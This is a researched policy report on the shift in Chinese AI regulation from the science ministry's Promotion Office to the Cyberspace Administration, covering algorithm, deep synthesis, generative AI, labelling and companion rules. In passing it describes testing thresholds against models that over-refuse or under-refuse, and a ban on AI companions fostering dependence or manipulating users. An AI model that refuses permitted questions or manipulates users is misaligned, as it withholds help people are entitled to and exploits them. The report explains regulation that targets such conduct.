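# China's New Generation AI Promotion Office and the Rise of the Cyberspace Administration

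## The Promotion Office and the science ministry's early lead, 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which set goals for research, industry and regulation up to 2030. Later that year the government opened a coordinating office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) to carry out the plan. The OECD's policy database lists the office as 国家新一代人工智能发展规划推进办公室. "Promotion Office" is closer to the Chinese than "Implementation Office", which some English translations use.

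From 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, took the lead in writing binding rules on AI, and in 2023 the Communist Party placed the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) under a new Party commission. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) says that MOST led from 2017 to early 2020, while the CAC played "only a marginal role", and that the CAC then dominated, with MOST "clearly secondary". Whether this was a transfer of power depends partly on how much power the Promotion Office and MOST ever had.

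### Ministries, Party commissions and kinds of rule

China has a state hierarchy and a Party hierarchy, and the Party hierarchy ranks higher. The State Council heads the executive branch, and ministries such as the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) answer to it. Party commissions belong to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The senior leaders who sit on a commission set policy direction in a field, and the relevant ministries are expected to follow. A commission usually has a standing office that prepares its decisions and checks that they are carried out.

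MOST plans and funds research. Two other State Council bodies matter for AI: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the government's economic planning ministry, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which handles industrial policy and telecoms. The CAC belongs to both the Party and state hierarchies, serving a Party commission under one name and regulating companies under another. The translation of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* notes that one of the issuing bodies, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, is also the CAC. The State Council gave the CAC authority over internet content, including enforcement, in 2014.

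China's Legislation Law allows ministries and agencies with administrative powers to issue departmental rules within their own fields. These rules rank below laws passed by the legislature and regulations issued by the State Council, but companies must obey them, and violations can bring warnings and limited fines. Principles, ethical norms and guidelines are soft law. An agency can praise those who follow them and make compliance a condition of benefits it grants, but it cannot fine anyone for ignoring them.

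### What the 2017 Plan set up

The plan began as a proposal from scientists. Li Meng, then a vice-minister of MOST, told a briefing of the State Council Information Office (2017) that Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's scientific academies had proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016. MOST, the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong, with other bodies that Li did not name. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, approved it.

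The plan's sixth and last section covers organisation. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it assigns overall coordination to the National Science and Technology Structural Reform and Innovation System Construction Leading Small Group, which the 2023 reorganisation abolished. This group deliberates on major policies and supervises the departments that carry out the plan's tasks. MOST, "together with relevant departments", runs the large AI research programmes. An office within MOST is "concretely responsible for moving the implementation of the plan forward", and an AI Strategy Advisory Committee studies long-range questions and assesses major policy decisions. The section also calls for annual implementation plans and regular evaluations of progress.

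Section VI also mentions the job of promoting AI laws and regulations, but in the passage on the leading small group, not in the single sentence about the office. The plan's targets include a first set of AI laws and regulations by 2025. Section V calls for research on civil and criminal liability, safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, and tougher discipline against the abuse of data, but it assigns none of this work to a named agency.

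MOST may have expected to do some of the regulating. At the July 2017 briefing, a reporter brought up the controversy over a Baidu driverless car driving on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road and asked how the government would handle such problems. Li replied that "we" would draw up targeted policies and regulations after thorough study. "We" could mean the ministry or the government as a whole.

### The launch and the membership question

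At MOST's kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017, Wang Zhigang, soon to become minister, announced the 27-member advisory committee. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering chaired it. The others were 16 more members of the two national academies, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has compiled Chinese government and press reports on the meeting.

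The five came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics, according to the membership table in Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). The table lists nobody from the CAC. The member closest to a security regulator was Li Bin, from a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Most of the others were engineers and computer scientists, but they also included an immunologist and an urban planner. Min Wanli, the member from Alibaba, told a Chinese newspaper that the committee's job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, especially on the AI industry.

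At the same meeting, MOST named the first companies to host "open innovation platforms", through which a large firm opens its AI tools to others in its field. USITO, a trade group for American technology firms in China, lists four in its notice *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*: Baidu for self-driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice.

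Published accounts disagree on when the Promotion Office was founded and how many agencies it included. Triolo and Goodrich write that the State Council established it in September 2017, under MOST "with 15 other agencies participating", which would make 16. CSET says it was founded at the November meeting, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions in all. The November date is better supported. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, puts the official creation four months after the July plan, and Triolo and Goodrich's own table of policy documents ties the office's announcement to the November kick-off. The State Council may have divided up responsibilities internally in September. The count is harder to settle, but 15 including MOST looks likelier than 16, because Ding also gives a total of 15 and CSET worked from Chinese official and press reports.

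It is unclear whether the CAC had a seat in the office, because no complete official list of members has been found. Ding reports that the announcement named only MOST and the NDRC. Triolo and Goodrich add that three organisations of the People's Liberation Army had seats. They also describe the CAC's likely part in AI policy at some length without mentioning a seat for it, which is weak evidence that it had none. A seat would not have made the CAC subordinate to MOST, and the CAC could have regulated without one.

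There is little public record of the office's work. On 15 February 2019 it held a work conference attended by the whole advisory committee. Apart from the launch, CSET found no other event in the Chinese press that the full committee attended. Most of what the office is supposed to have done between 2017 and 2021 was issued in the ministry's name, so it is hard for outsiders to distinguish the office's work from the ministry's.

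### Money, titles and test sites

MOST worked mainly through funding. Triolo and Goodrich describe it as a relatively small ministry that nonetheless controlled most of the central government's research funding. The main AI programme was a "major project" under the national Science and Technology Innovation 2030 scheme. Each year MOST published a call for applications that set out the tasks, budget and terms.

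The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2020 call for projects, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, offered about 560 million yuan (roughly 80 million US dollars) for 22 research tasks in basic theory, core techniques, sensing and chips, and economic applications. The ministry's *2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) offered 534 million yuan for 21 tasks, and one of its fields was the use of AI in "social governance", the official term for managing public order and services. Both calls averaged about 25 million yuan a task. Under the 2020 terms, a task would normally support one or two projects, each lasting three to five years and involving up to ten institutions.

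Most applicants also had to contribute their own money. In 2020 they had to put up at least two yuan for every yuan of state funds in core techniques and economic applications, and at least one yuan in sensing and chips. In 2021 the ratio rose to four to one for two farming tasks (an advice platform and a system for detecting livestock disease). These terms gave MOST a say over what universities and firms worked on together, but little influence over the largest companies, which could do without the money. Ding notes that Alibaba alone had announced 15 billion dollars of research spending on AI and related fields in October 2017.

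MOST launched ten more AI open innovation platforms in late August 2019 and used its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* to tell companies how to build them. There were fifteen platforms by the end of that October, according to a speech by Li Meng reported in Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Hosting a platform gave a company official recognition as the national leader in its branch of AI and a central position among that branch's smaller firms.

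Li's speech also covered the pilot zones, cities where local governments, with MOST's backing, demonstrated AI technology, tried out policies and ran what MOST called social experiments. *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence* dates the first zone, in Beijing, to 20 February 2019, five days after the Promotion Office's work conference, and Shanghai's to 22 May. Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei had brought the total to six by October, and Li said that counties would come next.

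None of these instruments could oblige a company to do anything it had not signed up for. A firm had to meet the terms of a MOST grant only if it took one. Losing a platform title would have embarrassed Baidu or Tencent, but it would not have stopped either from running a product. The pilot zones worked through city governments, and any measure a city tried applied only in that city.

As a ministry, MOST could issue departmental rules, just as the CAC could, but such rules must stay within the issuing agency's field, and MOST's field was research. Rules on how a video app ranks clips or what a chatbot may say to users fit much more naturally with an agency that already policed online content. The Promotion Office could not issue rules of its own, and its brief was to advance a development plan.

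### Principles without penalties

MOST produced only soft law on the conduct of AI developers, and did so through an expert committee. In 2019 the ministry set up a National New Generation AI Governance Committee, chaired by Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua University who also sat on the advisory committee. That June the committee published its Governance Principles for New Generation AI. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Li Meng presented them that October as a statement of China's basic attitude to developing AI responsibly.

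The principle on safety and controllability is worded as a goal that AI systems should keep becoming more transparent, explainable and reliable, and should gradually become auditable and traceable. It sets no deadline and makes nobody responsible for checking. "Agile governance" is mostly advice to the authorities themselves to respect the way the technology develops and to deal with risks as they appear.

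In July 2021 MOST published guidelines calling on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal committees to review the ethics of their research. In September the governance committee followed with a set of ethical norms for AI. These were more detailed than the 2019 principles and separately addressed the people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. Under one provision, people should be free to decline an AI service, stop interacting with it and shut the system down. A company that violated this provision would have faced no penalty. By then the CAC had published a draft of its binding rules on recommendation algorithms, which also dealt with letting users switch a system off.

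The soft law gave Chinese officials and researchers a shared vocabulary, and binding rules often start out as softer texts. But it was a very slight exercise of authority over companies, and MOST went no further in that direction before 2022.

### Other agencies with a claim

Even at the height of its lead, MOST shared AI policy with other agencies. In 2016 an AI programme under the "Internet Plus" policy had given the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC a mandate to advance the industry. Ding points out that the 2017 Plan put the office under MOST alone and did not mention the other three agencies, and takes this as some evidence of infighting between the ministries. In October 2017 the NDRC announced an AI industry alliance of more than 200 companies, which it would oversee with MIIT, MOST and the CAC. In December MIIT issued its own three-year action plan, with targets for products such as connected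 cars and service robots. Triolo and Goodrich judged these other bodies "equally influential", especially the NDRC, because it could grant subsidies at its own discretion and had a say in foreign investment decisions.

In February 2018, three months after the Promotion Office opened, two analysts who followed Chinese technology policy closely published their view of the CAC. It is the most useful contemporary evidence on whether the CAC's later role was a reversal. They expected the CAC to have less influence than MOST, the NDRC and MIIT over the industry's development, but already assumed that it would be largely responsible for the law of AI. They wrote that it would "focus primarily on the legal, regulatory, and standards issues surrounding AI and big data", and that its say over data privacy and cross-border data transfers would become more important. They named self-driving cars as an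 area where this would matter, and did not foresee that the first targets would be recommendation feeds and deepfakes.

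## The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, 2021 and 2022

On 17 September 2021 nine Party and government bodies, including MOST, issued guiding opinions on the algorithms that internet services use. DigiChina's English translation, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), lists the signatories in this order: the CAC, the Party's Central Propaganda Department, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Radio and Television Administration. The CAC's first place is more significant than MOST's fourth, because ministries sign in a customary order, whereas the CAC developed the document and issued it under its own serial number.

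The opinions set a target of about three years for building a system to govern algorithms. The CAC was to coordinate with other departments, including science and technology, and all of them were to share supervision. Officials were to monitor algorithms, assess their risks, including ideological ones, and create a filing system. Companies were to be responsible for what their algorithms did and, as Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) reported, to set up ethics reviews, which were MOST's area. The opinions were soft law, but they gave MOST a named role, on paper, in supervising online algorithms.

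MOST had no such part in the binding rule on recommendation algorithms. The CAC alone had published a draft on 27 August, three weeks before the opinions. When the final version came out on 31 December, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator had also signed it, but MOST and the propaganda, education, culture and broadcasting authorities had not. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, writes that the CAC usually drafts a rule itself, then brings in other agencies to win their support and add to its powers of enforcement.

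### Why an internet content regulator took the lead

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) writes that the algorithm rule grew out of a dispute between the Party and the news app Toutiao. ByteDance created Toutiao in 2012 and used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was not a media company, had no values to teach its users and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, soon replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three successive days.

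Sheehan thinks the central issue was who decides which news people see, though the complaint also covered vulgar content and dubious medical advertisements. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence. With a personalised feed, no person chose each story, and the selection followed readers' interests, so they could miss stories that the Party wanted everyone to see.

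The CAC already policed online content and could act at once. In December 2017 its Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers for a reprimand. Two days later the app shut its social news channel and made its default a channel of news that followed the Party's narratives. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

The CAC was also writing rules. On 30 October 2017, two weeks before MOST launched the Promotion Office, it issued a rule on new technology in online news. *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017), DigiChina's translation of the rule, shows that it put the CAC in charge of assessing the security of such technology. The Chinese text bases the level of assessment on a technology's "public opinion" properties and its capacity for "social mobilisation". A year later the CAC required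 any internet service with either trait to assess its own security. The China Media Project explained that the rules were meant to catch services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. The terms "public opinion" and "social mobilisation" reappear in the AI rules.

Public alarm brought deepfakes to the CAC's attention. In February 2019 an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video went viral. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. That November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator banned the use of deep learning to spread fake news and required labels on false audio and video. Sheehan considers these rules a hasty response to Zao and their scope vague. A month later, in a broader rule on online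 content, the CAC told platforms to adjust lists of top searches by hand and to use their recommendation systems to present "positive" material.

In 2019 the CAC asked an AI industry alliance, led in practice by a think tank under MIIT, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee named both in a five-year legislative programme. Sheehan credits the CAC with their inclusion. Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021) reported that by August 2021 the Party's propaganda department and other agencies were promising to govern algorithmic recommendations to stop "erroneous content".

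### What the two rules require

The CAC adopted each rule at one of its own meetings, and the other signatories consented, according to the official Chinese texts of both rules.

| | Algorithm rule | Deep synthesis rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, from the CAC alone | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Adopted | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 |
| Issued | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
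| Signatories, in order | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
| Fines set in the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some violations | None |

Both rules cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's measures on internet information services as their legal basis. The three laws already gave the CAC a coordinating role in their fields. Neither rule names a law on scientific research or the 2017 Plan as its basis.

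The algorithm rule covers five kinds of algorithm that supply information to users online: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a political catchphrase for uplifting content that suits the Party. Article 11 applies this to prominent places such as front pages, top searches and pop-up windows. Providers of online news need a licence and may not generate fake news.

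Users gained some rights against companies. An app must let them turn off personalised recommendations, with immediate effect. They can delete the tags an app has assigned them, and the provider must give them an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. Other articles forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits and protect the pay and rest of workers whose tasks are assigned by an algorithm.

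The rule also protects workers, so content control was not its only purpose. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described delivery riders running red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms, which caused a public outcry. Advisers who helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had led to the worker protections. The CAC's draft did not ban the use of algorithms for monopolistic behaviour. The final text did, and DigiChina attributes the addition to the market regulator.

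Penalties depend on which article a company violates. For some violations, including failure to provide the off switch, the CAC or another competent agency can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the agency must order it to suspend updates and pay a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,600 to US$16,000 at the time). Where a higher law already sets a penalty, that penalty applies instead. For violations of other articles, including those on positive energy, workers and prices, the rule sets no fine, and officials are to apply other laws and rules.

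Deep synthesis is the Chinese regulatory term for generating or altering text, images, sound or video by algorithm. Tencent's research institute promoted it in a 2020 report as a more neutral term than "deepfake". The change may have worked against Tencent, since the report discussed many uses besides face-swapping and the CAC's definition was just as broad, covering question-and-answer text and image enhancement.

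The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws, place most duties on the companies that provide such services. Providers must verify users' real identities, review what users put in and what comes out, and attach a technical mark to the result. If the output might mislead the public, they must also add a conspicuous label. A service that edits faces or voices must prompt its users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. If officials find a serious security risk, they can require a provider to suspend updates or new registrations. The provisions rely entirely on other laws for punishment.

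### A short-video app in the algorithm registry

The algorithm rule also created the algorithm registry, an online filing system that the CAC runs. For example, a short-video app might use an algorithm to choose each user's next clip and have millions of users, many of whom watch and share clips about current events. Such an app almost certainly has "public opinion properties", so its owner must file.

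The owner must file within ten working days of starting the service, giving its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) shows, from screenshots in the CAC's user manual, that the owner must also list each dataset used to train the algorithm, with its source, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. A separate page requires a security self-assessment as a PDF file. Filings cover algorithms rather than apps, so an owner may have to file several times. Some companies have made more than five filings for a single app.

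The filing goes to the national CAC or its provincial office. If the papers are complete, officials have thirty working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the public part. If something is missing, they must refuse the filing within the same period and explain why. Once a filing is accepted, the app must prominently display its number, with a link to the published entry. The owner has ten working days to report any change to the filed information and twenty to cancel the filing if the service closes.

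An owner who never files faces the warning, correction order and possible fine described above. If an owner submits false papers, the CAC can cancel the filing, with a fine in serious cases. The ten days to file begin only once the service is running, so the rule does not require owners to file before launching.

Adding a face-swapping filter would put more pressure on the app's owner. The Chinese text of the deep synthesis rule requires providers to follow the same filing procedure, and another article makes app stores check the filings and security assessments of deep synthesis apps. A store must act against an app that breaks the rules and can refuse to list it or take it down, which would hurt most apps far more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

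Neither rule gives MOST a task. It does not receive or review filings. The algorithm rule lists the CAC, the telecoms, police and market authorities, and "other relevant departments" for inspections, which leaves room for MOST to join in but does not name it. The deep synthesis rule names only the CAC, telecoms and police authorities as supervisors. It also refers providers to the requirements of the publishing, culture and broadcasting authorities, but does not mention MOST.

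### What changed, and what was too vague to enforce

The duty to provide an off switch is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can open an app and look for the switch. It also gave legal force to an idea from the governance committee's ethical norms of September 2021.

The delivery platforms responded even to loosely worded duties. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. The delivery company Meituan stated in its public filing that its algorithm made four estimates of the delivery time and used the longest. Sheehan does not claim that riders' lives improved, and most of the evidence he cites shows continuing hardship. Public anger in 2020 had also pressured the platforms before the rule existed, so the changes cannot be attributed to the rule alone.

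The CAC at first learned less from the registry than its design might suggest. The first thirty entries, published in August 2022, included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance but gave little detail. The entry for top searches on Weibo, a social media platform, explained that the algorithm adds up measures of searching, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du point out that anyone could have guessed this. They also found no sign that companies had to hand over their code. At one meeting, ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simple language because the CAC's officials understood so little of the technical detail. Even so, officials learned from the filings which algorithms existed and what to ask about next. Sheehan reports that regulators later used the registry almost as a licensing system for generative AI.

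"Positive energy" is much harder to enforce as law. The rule does not define it or set an amount that a feed must contain, so an official could hardly prove that a feed of cooking videos had too little. A violation also carries no fine of its own. The CAC can still use the duty as grounds for informal pressure. It had forced changes at Toutiao in 2017 and 2018 without any such article, by summoning managers and blocking downloads, so companies had reason to be cautious. The provisions on "unreasonable" price differences and on placing labels in a "reasonable position" give officials similar discretion, although a technical standard clarified the labelling duty in 2023.

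### Whether the CAC took this ground from MOST

The best evidence for a transfer of power is that MOST signed the guiding opinions in September 2021, which stated its role in supervision, but was absent from the binding rule in December. The algorithm and deep synthesis rules also overlapped with MOST's work on ethics. Both require companies to set up technology ethics reviews, and under the algorithm rule the CAC or its partners can fine a company that fails to do so. MOST had been urging such reviews since July 2021, but only through non-binding documents.

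On recommendation feeds and deepfakes, though, MOST had no rule for the CAC to replace. It had not licensed news apps, summoned their managers or handled complaints about them. The CAC had been doing such work since at least 2017, while MOST was setting up the Promotion Office. Singer and Sheehan's description of the CAC as marginal before 2020 fits the policies labelled "AI", but not the algorithms that ran news apps. The algorithm rule never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Sheehan writes in his 2023 paper that MOST took "a back seat" on the two rules, and that its focus on research and development made it less suited to regulating online content.

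MOST was also gaining influence within its own field. In March 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on ethics in science and technology. The opinions, based on MOST's draft from the previous July, named AI as one of three areas of particular concern. The CAC's two rules mostly covered an area that MOST had never regulated, and the two agencies' work overlapped mainly in ethics review inside companies. In 2023 Sheehan thought MOST might become more prominent again as regulators turned to the underlying technology, including how developers train their models.

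## The 2023 generative AI measures and the rules that followed

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound, video or code. It published the draft alone, as it had the drafts of its two earlier rules. Sheehan infers that the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau wrote it, based on which office collected comments. A different bureau had apparently written the algorithm and deep synthesis rules. The comment period closed on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. On 13 July the CAC and six other agencies published the final text as interim measures, which took effect on 15 August.

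### What changed between April and July

The draft set two standards that no developer of a large language model could meet. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), states that generated content "shall be true and accurate" and that providers must be able to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Language models make false statements however carefully a company trains them, and the web pages they learn from contain fiction, opinion and mistakes. The final measures require providers to make an effort instead of giving a guarantee. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, by Han Kun Law Offices (2023), compares the two texts article by article.

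| Provision | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to guarantee it | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
| Unacceptable output | Providers prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
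| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Only services with "public opinion" properties or a capacity for "social mobilisation" |
| Fine set in the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The political requirements remained in place. Output must still uphold "socialist core values" and must not incite subversion or separatism. Providers still need lawful sources of training data, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

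The change in scope is harder to judge because the draft was ambiguous. Huang and colleagues translated it as covering the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services to the public. The Chinese sentence could also mean that the draft covered development only when it led to a public service. The final text resolved this by explicitly exempting work that a developer does not offer to the public in China.

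Scholars and companies pressed for the changes. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese researchers held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar amendments. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, the experts objected especially to the guarantee on training data. MERICS also ranks the measures among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported months of consultation with industry and said lawyers were concerned that the draft made platform operators responsible for most of the governance of AI content.

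The timing helped them, because China's economy had grown by only 3.1 per cent in 2022 and American export controls introduced that October threatened the country's supply of advanced chips. The leadership was also winding down its campaign against large technology companies, as Ye (2023) noted in *China says generative AI rules to apply only to products*. None of these accounts attributes an amendment to MOST, but this is only weak evidence that MOST played no part, since ministries can object to a draft in private.

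### The seven signatories

The signatories were, in order, the CAC, the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration. MOST had signed neither of the CAC's earlier AI rules. The draft had cited three laws as its basis, on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The final text added the Science and Technology Progress Law, the main statute behind MOST's work.

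The measures give MOST very little to do. Article 16 requires eight kinds of authority, including those for science and technology, to manage generative AI services "according to their respective duties", and it gives MOST no task of its own. The revisers replaced some references to the CAC with broader wording about "relevant competent departments", which lets MOST take part in inspections. But only the national CAC was made responsible for arranging technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, and it kept control of the filing system.

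The order in which agencies signed the 2023 measures probably means less than two accounts suggest. Singer and Sheehan treat it as a partial measure of influence and emphasize the NDRC's second place. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) took the listing of the NDRC and MOST above MIIT and the police ministry as a sign of emphasis on innovation. But after the CAC, the ministries appear in their customary sequence, as they did in the 2021 guiding opinions, where MOST was also fourth. The education ministry ranked above MOST both times, yet nobody argues that it had more influence over AI.

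It is useful to know which agencies signed a rule and which one led. The NDRC's signature on the 2023 measures is significant because it had not signed the CAC's AI rules of 2021 and 2022. A signature shows that an agency agreed to the text and accepted some connection with it, but outsiders cannot tell from it who wrote a clause, who won an argument, or whether the agency did anything afterwards.

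### Research outside the measures

The exemption covers companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Without filing anything under the measures, a university laboratory can train a model with a MOST grant and publish a paper about it, and a bank can give its own staff a chatbot. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) concluded in *平衡与发展*, a commentary for Han Kun, that the exemption greatly reduced the burden on developers at the research stage and eased companies' worries about internal use.

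Much of the research that MOST funds therefore fell outside the CAC's new rule, but the exemption did not make MOST the regulator of that research. The exemption covers only systems that the public cannot use, and many of the companies in MOST's programmes build products for the public. Laboratories also remain subject to the general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

Once a developer decides to launch a product, the measures also apply to the research behind it, including the data used in pre-training and fine-tuning. If people label that data, the developer must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works. A company that hopes to release a model has to prepare for these questions before training it, so the exemption protects academic research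 much better than commercial development.

### Testing and filing

The measures leave the details of a security assessment to other documents. The most important is the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, which TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, published in February 2024. Developers must manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent must pass. They may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful.

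The document also sets tests for the finished model. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Staff draw at least 1,000 of these questions and check the model's answers by hand, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that avoids these subjects altogether will fail.

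Developers could measure whether they met these thresholds, which they could not do with the draft's requirement that content be true. The thresholds are formally only a standard, but developers submit an assessment based on them when they file. Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC also sends specialised teams to audit companies, paying particular attention to how models answer politically sensitive questions.

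A developer whose service could influence public opinion must file through its provincial cyberspace office and get clearance before launch. This is stricter than the algorithm rule, which allows filing after launch. A developer whose app only calls a model already on file registers with the local office instead. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

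Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025, for a total of 748. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that use filed models.

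Singer and Sheehan see the faster approvals in 2024 as a sign that the authorities had grown more confident that they could control models' output, though more applicants would also produce more approvals. The CAC does not report refusals in its notices, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of applicants pass.

### Labels, extreme risks and AI companions

The CAC continued to lead joint rules after 2023, but MOST did not sign the two main ones that followed.

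| Rule | Issued | In force | Signatories, in order | Did MOST sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC, NDRC, Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, National Radio and Television Administration | Yes |
| Labelling measures | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, National Radio and Television Administration | No |
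| Human-like interaction measures | April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | No |

The labelling measures require AI-generated content to carry a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that cyberspace authorities had run a campaign that removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign also covered impersonation, false information and harm to minors, so the totals do not show how many offenders had only left off a label.

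The human-like interaction measures cover AI companions and other services that imitate a person and offer sustained emotional contact. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. Zhang and Cai (2026) report in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* that services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a security assessment to the provincial cyberspace office. Providers must also have a system for reviewing the ethics of their technology. MOST had promoted such reviews since 2021, but it did not sign this rule either.

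Companies changed their products before the vaguer terms of the companion rule had been tested. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the features for user-built AI characters in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, the day the rule took effect. Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said in an interview for *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别"野蛮生长"* (Song and Wen, 2026) that the main reasons for the closures were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. Companies could not easily tell what would count as emotional interaction.

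The CAC's organisations have also begun to address risks beyond online content. In September 2025 TC260 and CNCERT, a body that coordinates responses to cyberattacks, published the AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0. The framework is soft law and classifies a long list of risks, including the loss of human control over AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), Sheehan says that TC260 is using it to guide new technical standards, many of them from a new working group on AI safety and security. If those standards become part of the tests before launch, as TC260's earlier requirements did, the CAC will have influence over risks that have little to do with online speech.

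### The NDRC as unannounced coordinator

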